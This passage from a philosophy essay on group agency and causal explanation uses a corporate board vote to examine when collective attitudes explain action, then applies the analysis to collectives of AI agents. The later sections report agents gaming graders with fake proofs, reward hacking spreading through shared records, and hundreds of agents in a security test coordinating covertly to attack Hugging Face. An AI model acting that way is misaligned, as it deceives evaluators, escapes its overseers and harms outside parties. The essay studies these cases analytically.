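|---|---|---|
| The board judges that p and q | in 16 of 16 profiles | in 0 of 48 |
| Most directors accept the conclusion | in 10 of 10 | in 6 of 54 |
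| Ann accepts the conclusion | in 9 of 16 | in 7 of 48 |
| The directors give exactly the answers shown above | in 1 of 1 | in 15 of 63 |

The board's judgment programs for the closure, because the factory closes whichever of the 16 profiles realizes the judgment. The judgment is also a difference-maker, because without it the factory stays open. The property "most directors accept the conclusion" programs for the closure too, since two directors who accept the conclusion are enough to carry both votes. But it is not a difference-maker, because the factory also closes in the six profiles where most directors don't accept the conclusion. Ann's opinion doesn't program for the closure and isn't a difference-maker.

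These figures cover every profile, whereas List and Menzies consider only the situations most like the actual one. If we measure likeness by how many of the six answers change, the board's judgment still passes, and the exact answers still fail. For instance, Leo could accept p in the case above and the factory would still close. The directors' support for the conclusion does better on this measure than in the table. Suppose Ann and Raj accept both premises and Leo rejects both. Then any single change of answer that ends the majority for the conclusion also defeats one of the premises, and the factory stays open. The directors' support therefore makes a difference in three of the ten profiles where most of them accept the conclusion.

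With more premises, a group's attitudes can differ more from its members' attitudes. In an example from List, a board will install a safety device if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the firm can afford it. Each of three directors rejects a different premise. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the board installs a device that none of the directors thinks it should install. This needn't be common. If all 512 combinations of the directors' answers were equally likely, it would happen in about 9% of the cases in which the board installs the device (6 of 64 combinations).

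### Votes plus a rule

All of this depends on the voting procedure. If the directors voted directly on the conclusion, the motion to close the factory would fail in the six profiles where only one director accepts it, even if every director held the same opinions as before.

The procedure can also give directors a reason to vote insincerely. Raj thinks the company can't afford the closure. If he votes against p, although he believes it, p loses two to one and he gets what he wants. List mentions an argument by Lars Moen that we can't adequately explain strategic behavior like this unless we look at individuals. List accepts that some explanations require looking inside the group, but denies that social scientists could do without group agents for every purpose. In Raj's case, the board's judgment still settles whether the factory closes, but we can't understand why the board reached that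 judgment without knowing why Raj voted against p.

An individualist will say that the board's judgment consists of three people's votes and a rule, and this seems right. Anyone who has the six answers and the rule can work out the judgment in a few seconds, as *How to Be a Redundant Realist* would lead us to expect.

The example also supports List and Pettit, though, because the directors' opinions on the conclusion alone don't determine what the board will do. There are nine profiles in which Ann accepts the conclusion and Raj and Leo reject it, and the factory closes in two of them.

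Whether the individualist's redescription eliminates the group attitude depends on what it includes. A list of the six answers that the directors actually gave omits the fact that other answers would have had the same result. The individualist does better to say that a majority accepted p, a majority accepted q, and the company acts on such majorities. This omits nothing, because it fits exactly the same 16 combinations of answers as "the board judged that p and q". But it therefore restates the board's judgment instead of eliminating it, since for this board, using this procedure, judging that p and q just is having those two majorities and treating them as decisive.

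I think most individualists could accept that. It would be a problem only for those who think the board's judgment adds nothing to the record of who voted for what.

The restatement becomes more awkward when a group's judgments last longer than a single meeting. Suppose a board with different directors accepted q two years ago, and the present board treats the matter as closed, though perhaps none of its directors would vote for q today. List points out that groups often form intentions in this path-dependent way, with past decisions committing them to something their members no longer much support. An individualist can describe this case too, by referring to old votes and the habit of respecting the minutes. But this description differs from the one about two current majorities, although both fit a board that thinks it can afford to close the factory. To cover every such case in individual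 terms, we would again need a long list of descriptions joined by "or".

Economists treat firms as agents that maximize expected profit, and some theorists of international relations treat states as rational players in a game. List argues that if such explanations are indispensable, we have provisional grounds for thinking that firms and states really are agents, just as physicists have grounds for believing in electromagnetic fields. This conclusion is stronger than the program model requires. Someone who thinks that "the board judged" is only a convenient description of the votes and the rule can still accept that what the phrase describes programs for the closure.

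### The board and the plant manager

In *Group Agency, Responsibility, and Control* (2013), Anders Strand criticizes List and Pettit's account of how a group and one of its members can both control the same action. He calls this question the "combined control problem" in a conference abstract in Lund University's *Social Complexes* (2013).

The objection is that if causes are difference-makers, the group and the member can't both be causes of the act. The board's intention made a difference to whether the factory closed, but the plant manager's decision didn't, because her deputy was ready to take over. On this view, the board caused the closure and the manager who locked the gates did not, which is hard to believe. Strand thinks the usual ways of stating the problem misrepresent the causes involved, and he proposes a notion of "structural control" to explain how combined control by a group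 and a member is possible.

Szigeti, who is mainly interested in moral responsibility, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the group's intention excludes its realizer as a cause, the members lose control of the act. If both are causes, Szigeti argues, the group and the members have the same effects for the same reasons, and the group's causal role adds nothing to theirs.

Pettit answers that the group makes the act resilient, meaning that it would have been done even if this member had not done it, while the member makes the difference to who does it.

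| | If the board had not intended closure | If the plant manager had refused |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody locks the gates | no | yes |
| The plant manager locks the gates | no | no |

The plant manager's decision makes a difference only to the second fact, while the board's intention makes a difference to the first. The board's intention isn't a full difference-maker for the second fact, though the table might suggest it is, because the board could have had the same intention on a day when the plant manager was ill and her deputy locked the gates.

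This answer changes what we are explaining. The objection was about one act, and Pettit divides it into two facts, each with its own difference-maker. The division is reasonable and resembles Garfinkel's treatment of the fox and the rabbit. A journalist who asks why the factory closed and a friend who asks why the plant manager went along with it want different answers. But dividing the act doesn't show that the board and the plant manager both made a difference to the same thing.

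Pettit needs this answer less than List does. On the program model, the plant manager's decision and the board's intention are both causally relevant to a single event, since her decision led to the gates being locked and the board's intention ensured that somebody's decision would. The conflict arises only if causes must be difference-makers. List still thinks the program model works on its own terms, but now prefers to argue that a corporate intention is the difference-making cause of a corporate action. Anyone who takes this view has to explain what the plant manager did if she didn't cause the closure.

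Part of the explanation may be that the objection combines two different problems. Exclusion, as List and Menzies understand it, holds between a property and its realizer. The plant manager's decision in December is a later link in the causal chain from the directors' judgment in March, not a realizer of that judgment. If nobody could have replaced her, both the board's intention and her decision would have made a difference to the closure, just as a spark and the curtain it ignites can both make a difference to a house burning down. Her decision fails to make a difference because she is replaceable, not because the board is at a higher level. List himself doubts that people and groups belong to entirely separate levels, since a person can, for example, sue a corporation.

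Exclusion applies more directly to the directors. Their exact answers realized the board's judgment, and those answers as a whole were not a difference-maker. Szigeti moves too quickly from this to the conclusion that no individual director made a difference. When only Ann and Raj accept p, the factory would have stayed open if Raj had voted against p and the other five answers had been the same.

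List argues that individual members usually aren't pivotal unless the vote is very close. On a board of three, votes are nearly always close. In 15 of the 16 profiles in which the board accepts both premises, at least one director could have reversed the decision by changing a single answer; the exception is unanimity on both premises. List's argument is much stronger for an electorate or a large shareholders' meeting, where probably nobody's vote is decisive. But the members' votes together still bring about the result, and it seems odd to say that none of them had any part in causing it merely because there were more votes than needed. The program model avoids this problem because it has no absence condition.

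### Beliefs, goals and cohesion

A property of a group can program for what the group does without being one of its attitudes. Suppose the company's managers have worked together for fifteen years and trust one another. This cohesion might program for the closure being finished by December. If the logistics manager falls behind, one of several colleagues will notice and help. Many different patterns of friendship could realize the cohesion. In a company full of feuds, the closure might have taken two years. Cohesion therefore seems to program for what the company does as well as the board's judgment does.

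But cohesion, unlike the board's judgment that the factory can no longer compete, isn't about anything. That judgment can be false. It can also conflict with the board's other judgments, such as that orders will double next year, and the board might notice the conflict and have to give one of them up. Together with the company's aim of making money, the judgment makes closing the factory sensible. Cohesion has none of these features, and would have helped the managers expand the factory just as quickly.

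The distinction helps with another of Szigeti's objections, that a program only predicts what members will do. Suppose people with a certain psychological and social profile are very likely to commit a certain crime. If one person who fits the profile doesn't commit it, another probably will, so the profile programs for the crime. Yet it would make no sense to say that the profile controls anyone. Szigeti notes that Jackson and Pettit themselves described the boiling of the water in the flask as an abstract statistic. A defender of group control might reply that a company, unlike a profile, adopts its own policies and gives instructions. Szigeti answers that members give all these instructions, so the same question arises about them.

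Szigeti is right that programming isn't enough for the kind of control an agent has. A statistical profile can meet Pettit's conditions, and so can a mob. In Szigeti's example of the storming of the Bastille, many other crowds could have taken the fortress, and it would not have fallen without one. We can cite the mob to explain the fall of the Bastille without supposing that the mob had beliefs distinct from those of its members. So calling the board's state a *judgment* needs some other justification.

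A group's response to changed circumstances can be evidence that its attitudes help to explain what it does. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) holds that a group agent must be organized so that it can act flexibly as its goals require, across a range of situations, and must be able to make and honor commitments. List similarly thinks it good evidence of agency if ascribing beliefs and desires to something best explains its behavior and makes that behavior intelligible. Suppose a company intends to close its factory, and the firm that was going to remove the machinery goes bankrupt. The company will hire another firm. If the board then learns that a competitor has collapsed and the factory can make money after all, it will probably call off the closure. The company's intention and judgment help to explain both responses, but its cohesion explains at most how fast they came.

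A single vote is therefore weak evidence of a group attitude. If three strangers on a train answered two questions and agreed to act on the majorities, they would have the same 64 possible profiles as the board, and the same 16 would lead to acceptance. Their joint verdict would program for whatever they did next. But if they never dealt with one another again after that, there would be little reason to say that they believed anything as a group.

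Attitudes and structural properties can still explain the same event together. The board's judgment of the factory's prospects explains why the company closed it rather than modernizing it. The closure may have taken nine months rather than two years because the managers got on well.

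## Do collectives of AI agents have attitudes that explain what they do?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that works through a task over many steps with little human direction. Developers now run such agents in groups that divide work, check one another's results and leave notes for whoever takes over. People talk about these groups much as they talk about boards, saying that the team judged an update safe or that the swarm was trying to cheat.

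List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to take talk of collective attitudes seriously. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. Humans meet it with biological hardware, robots with electronic hardware and companies with social hardware, so List suggests that we can view a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people. A collective of AI agents would have partly electronic and partly social hardware, since its members are programs and an organization holds them together.

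The definition also leaves many groups out. When workers go on strike, or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, List thinks that only the individuals are agents, even if they share an intention. So working together towards one result isn't enough to make a collective of AI agents an agent itself.

List relies here on the argument that social science can't do without group agents, not on Jackson and Pettit's program model. Applying that model to AI collectives therefore goes beyond both what List argues and the newer research on AI collectives discussed below.

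A group attitude can compete with individual attitudes only if the individual agents have some. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that many AI systems do, if beliefs are representations of what things are like and desires are representations of targets. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List's view with an older, stricter one, on which individual people have intentions because each has a conscious mind, and a collective's agency is only the sum of its members'. The older view gives us more reason to attribute intentions to directors than to their board, but no more reason to attribute them to single AI agents than to their collective, unless the single agents are conscious.

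### Modeling a group as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a behavioral test. By this test, a group counts as a collective agent if treating it as a single agent with a single goal lets us correctly predict how it will respond to changes.

Their simplest example is a common design for a learning program that pairs an "actor" with a "critic". The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet the researchers prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximizes reward. So a system can have a goal, in this behavioral sense, that none of its parts has.

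They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizens differ in how much they gain from their own country's pollution and lose from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

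| How each country decides | Error, treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report what each level is worth to them and pay for their effect on others (the VCG mechanism) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A lottery picks one citizen, who decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Compared with the baseline, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95.0% under VCG and by 88.6% under median voting, but increased it by 9.3% under the lottery. The program model suggests that this is because many different patterns of preference have the same median, and a country responds to its neighbors in the same way under all of them, while in the lottery it matters a great deal which citizen wins.

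However, a group can pass the test even if the goal belongs to only one member. A country with a permanent dictator would pass almost perfectly, because the dictator's preferences would predict everything the country did.

### Voters, a leader and a swarm

Suppose a software company uses AI agents to decide whether to release an update and, if so, to release it. The company could organize the agents in at least three ways.

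| Design | Candidate group attitude | What could realize it | Would the outcome survive a different realizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents vote on whether the update fixes the fault and whether it is safe, and a short program counts the votes | The judgment that it does and it is | Any set of answers with a majority for each | Yes |
| A lead agent writes a plan and gives tasks to workers | The intention to release the update on Friday | The lead agent's plan | Yes, if only the workers change; otherwise it depends on what keeps the plan in force |
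| Hundreds of agents read and write a shared log, with nobody in charge | The aim of getting the update out | Many patterns of individual aims and messages | Often |

The voting team works like the board of three directors. It has the same 64 profiles of opinion, 16 of which lead to release, so its judgment programs for the release. But the software that counts the votes may delete them a second later, and then the team resembles the strangers on the train who voted once and never met again. It would be more like a board if it stored its verdicts, later agents had to treat them as settled, and a new bug report could make the team reopen the question.

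In the team with a leader, the plan may just be the lead agent's attitude. If a worker crashes, the leader gives the task to another worker, and the update still goes out on Friday. The plan therefore programs for the release, much as the board's intention programmed for the locking of the gates. But this shows only that one agent's intention can program for what other agents do, as a general's intention can for the actions of replaceable soldiers.

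We could test whether the plan belongs to the team by replacing the leader. If the new leader starts again with a different plan, the old plan belonged to the old leader. If the new leader finds the plan in a shared file and carries on, the plan has outlasted the agent who wrote it, though perhaps only because a second agent has now adopted it. The case for a group intention is stronger if the workers would hold any leader to the plan, roughly as a company's strategy binds its chief executive. They might, for instance, refuse instructions that contradict the plan until the team has changed it through some procedure.

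The swarm's outcome may be very secure, because if one agent doesn't push the update along, another will. But Garfinkel's foxes were just as hard for the rabbit to escape, and nobody thinks a fox population has intentions, so a secure outcome doesn't show that the swarm has them.

A collective of AI agents may lack the means to stop its members from cheating, even when some of them object. The technology site tbreak summarizes a September 2026 case study of a swarm of 100 agents working on proofs. One agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library. In the first documented run, the swarm had solved 37 problems honestly before the trick helped it clear the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected. They checked the fakes, warned other agents, refused to take part and proposed stricter checks, but they had no tools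 for stopping anyone.

List allows for deep disagreement inside a group agent, so the swarm could still have intended to cheat even though some of its agents objected. But a company whose staff disagree about a policy usually has some way to decide what it will do. The swarm had no such procedure, just some agents who cheated and others who complained about it.

### Three copies of the same voter

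Unlike a board's directors, the members of an AI team may be copies of one model. Suppose the three voters always give the same answers as each other. There are four ways to answer the two questions, so only four of the 64 profiles occur, and only one of these leads to release.

If the agents are perfect copies, the team releases the update if and only if the team judges that it works and is safe. The same is true of the judgment of most of the agents and of the first agent's judgment, so no observation of the team at work could tell us which of the three matters. On the board of directors, the three corresponding judgments matched the decisions to very different degrees.

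We could still find out by testing the counting program alone. Given made-up votes, it would release the update in all 16 profiles, including the 15 that never occur. Whether this counts as part of the explanation depends on which account we accept. Jackson and Pettit's account requires only that other realizers would have had the same result, and they would have. List and Menzies's account considers the closest situation in which the exact answers are different. In that situation all three copies change their answers together, and the update may not go out. So the exact answers make a difference too, just as scarlet did in the laboratory that owned only scarlet and cyan cards.

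The information about the other 15 profiles is true and useful to an engineer who plans to replace one copy with a different model, but it explains little about this release. The other profiles help explain the board of directors' decision because its members could easily have disagreed.

Shared training explains more here. Suppose the model tends to overlook a certain kind of security flaw, and the update contains one. That tendency explains why all three agents missed the flaw, and implies that any other three copies would have missed it too. This is the sort of comparative information Jackson and Pettit have in mind, but it is about the model rather than the team. The tendency also explains why voting didn't help. If each agent makes a certain mistake 10% of the time, a majority of three independent agents makes it 2.8% of the time, while a majority of three copies that always make the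 same mistakes makes it 10% of the time.

Shared training does more to explain why the agents agreed than why they approved this update and rejected the last one. To explain those decisions, we need to know what was in the updates.

Perfect agreement is also unrealistic. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can disagree even about the same question. Suppose the usual answer to both questions is yes, but each answer from each copy has an independent 5% chance of being no. About a quarter of the releases would then come from the other 15 profiles. In about one release in 80, the team would release an update that at least two of its three agents thought it shouldn't. So even a little variation can make a group's judgment differ from those of most of its members, although someone might have to watch many votes to see it happen.

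### A cheat that spreads

Copies can differ much more than this if they see different things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Most experiments used copies of a single model.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced whatever answer the test expected.

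When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code that showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This is good evidence for a structural explanation. Training can't explain why one agent cheated while another copy of the same model, with the same instructions, reported the faulty test, because both had the same training. The record differed, so the explanation concerns the agent's position in a team. The structure can also start the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated,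 compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and none of the code had a label. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In the networks, 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is less well controlled than the experiments that changed only the record, because the warnings affected both how many agents had cheating neighbors and what those agents did. Still, together with those experiments, it strongly suggests that the cheat passed from neighbor to neighbor.

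However, the structure had these effects only with certain agents and certain problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On another problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. So an accepted cheat in the record programs for more cheating only in teams of certain models. Similarly, unemployment presumably wouldn't lead to burglaries in a town where no one was willing to steal.

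These results can be explained without a group attitude. They fit an account in which each agent read the record and found in it a method that worked, permission to use it, or both. This is simpler than attributing to the group a shared judgment that cheating is acceptable, though Vaid does say that the automatic check supplied a "group norm". Permission seems to matter, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The method seems to matter too, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

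A team with a policy would also be likely to pass it on. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. The tendency to cheat seems to have stayed mostly with the agent who had seen the cheat.

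An individualist could correctly reply that "this agent saw an accepted cheat" is a fact about an individual, just as "people who need money" was about individuals in the unemployment case. But someone who wants to prevent the cheating has to change what the record contains or who can see it, and might achieve little by studying each agent alone.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

Vaid's agents mostly copied one another, whereas agents in a July 2026 incident also assigned each other tasks. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

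We might naturally say that the swarm wanted to beat the test and attacked Hugging Face to find out how. Whether we need a collective goal to explain the attack depends on which alternative we contrast it with, as Garfinkel would expect.

Many similar individual goals seem to be enough to explain why hundreds of agents joined and not just a few. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a short summary of the same inquiry, reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that a second accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so most of the agents were copies of the same model. Many also had the same problem, because their tasks were impossible to complete as intended. METR had an AI system classify the reasons for joining in the written reasoning of 100 agents who joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have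 several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scoring, 25 had an assignment or a place in a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, but if they are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason to join that concerned its own test.

Selection may also have made the agents look more united than they were. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Similarly, a survey of people at a protest will find widespread support for its cause, but that doesn't mean the protest persuaded them.

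The agents attacked Hugging Face on that day, instead of continuing with their other projects, because one agent had found a way in, another had confirmed it, and the news was on the board. This explanation has to mention the board, but it doesn't have to mention any goals other than those of the agents who read it.

The behaviour of several agents is harder to explain. They ran experiments that would probably end their own attempts but might teach the others something. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have no reason to do this. But an individual agent can want to help others, just as people give blood to strangers, so the explanation doesn't require the collective to have had a goal. Some of these agents also believed that they had already ruined their own chances, so they had less to lose. One wrote that it should "obey collective", which shows only that the agent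 itself had an attitude towards the collective.

Roles that outlast the agents who hold them are better evidence. In one small team, a single agent was responsible for a shared file. The file disappeared and that agent didn't respond. A teammate looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file. When the missing agent came back, it thanked the teammate. The team's rules about who may do what help explain why the file reappeared. An explanation that mentions only each agent's wish to pass its own test is poor because it leaves those rules out. The case is close to that of the deputy who locks the gates when the plant manager is ill.

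The board also had rules for objecting. When one agent asked the others for consent to email an outside researcher, another vetoed the idea and the first agent dropped it. But the rules didn't always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard no objections, and went ahead.

A few coordinators organized much of the work, so some of the swarm's apparent plans may have been theirs. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all assignments made while it was active. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped, but many other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process. The fall doesn't show whether the collective had an aim without its coordinators, because losing that many agents would have looked much the same even if the coordinators weren't essential.

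### How to tell a real group attitude from an idle one

A group attitude is idle if it adds nothing to what we already know from the members' attitudes and how they affect one another. It is usually hard to check whether a human board's attitude is idle, because nobody can rerun a meeting with one director replaced. Researchers can often do this kind of test with AI agents by saving the state of a whole collective, changing one thing and running it many times. This lets them measure the comparative information that Jackson and Pettit care about.

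| What the researcher does | Expected if the attitude is real | Expected if it is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces members one at a time, including any leader, with agents from another model | The collective keeps its aim | The aim leaves with certain agents, or with the original model |
| Blocks the current plan | Members divide up the work in a new way and pursue the same aim | Each agent looks for its own way around, or gives up |
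| Tells a few members that the aim has become pointless | The news leads the collective to reconsider | Those few stop and the rest carry on |
| Puts two contradictory conclusions in the shared record | Members notice the conflict and settle it | Different members act on different conclusions |
| Arranges a vote in which the procedure gives a result that most members reject | Members act on the group's result | Members act on their own opinions |

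The disputed vote is the most useful of these cases because the individual and collective explanations predict different outcomes. In the other cases, an individualist may be able to explain the collective's behavior by members who happen to want the same thing. That explanation fails if most members think the update is unsafe but release it anyway because the team has judged it safe. For the case to work as a test, the members must be free not to release it. If the program that counts the votes also releases the update, the result shows only that the program works.

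If the members of a collective are all copies of one model, replacing one with another copy is a poor test of whether the group has an aim. The new copy would probably continue the old one's work anyway, because it has the same tendencies. The replacements should therefore come from another model. Even then, a model like Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments might refuse to continue a project that breaks the rules. Its refusal wouldn't show that the earlier collective had no aim, just as a company may have planned to evade taxes even if honest new directors would have abandoned the plan. The first tests should use harmless aims that any of the models would accept.

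Researchers could also make Jørgensen and colleagues' test stricter by replacing its baseline, which predicts no change, with a model of many similar agents that have individual goals and read the same messages. If this model predicts the collective's behavior as well as the one-agent model does, the group attitude may still be a useful summary, but there is little reason to think it is anything more.

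The tests may give different results for different parts of one collective. The small team that replaced its missing file might pass several, because it had roles, a record of earlier decisions and a way to object. The 1,200 agents on the message board might fail most of them. If so, it would be reasonable to say that the team intended to keep its file in place, and to attribute the size of the attack to hundreds of agents who wanted similar things and could read the same board.
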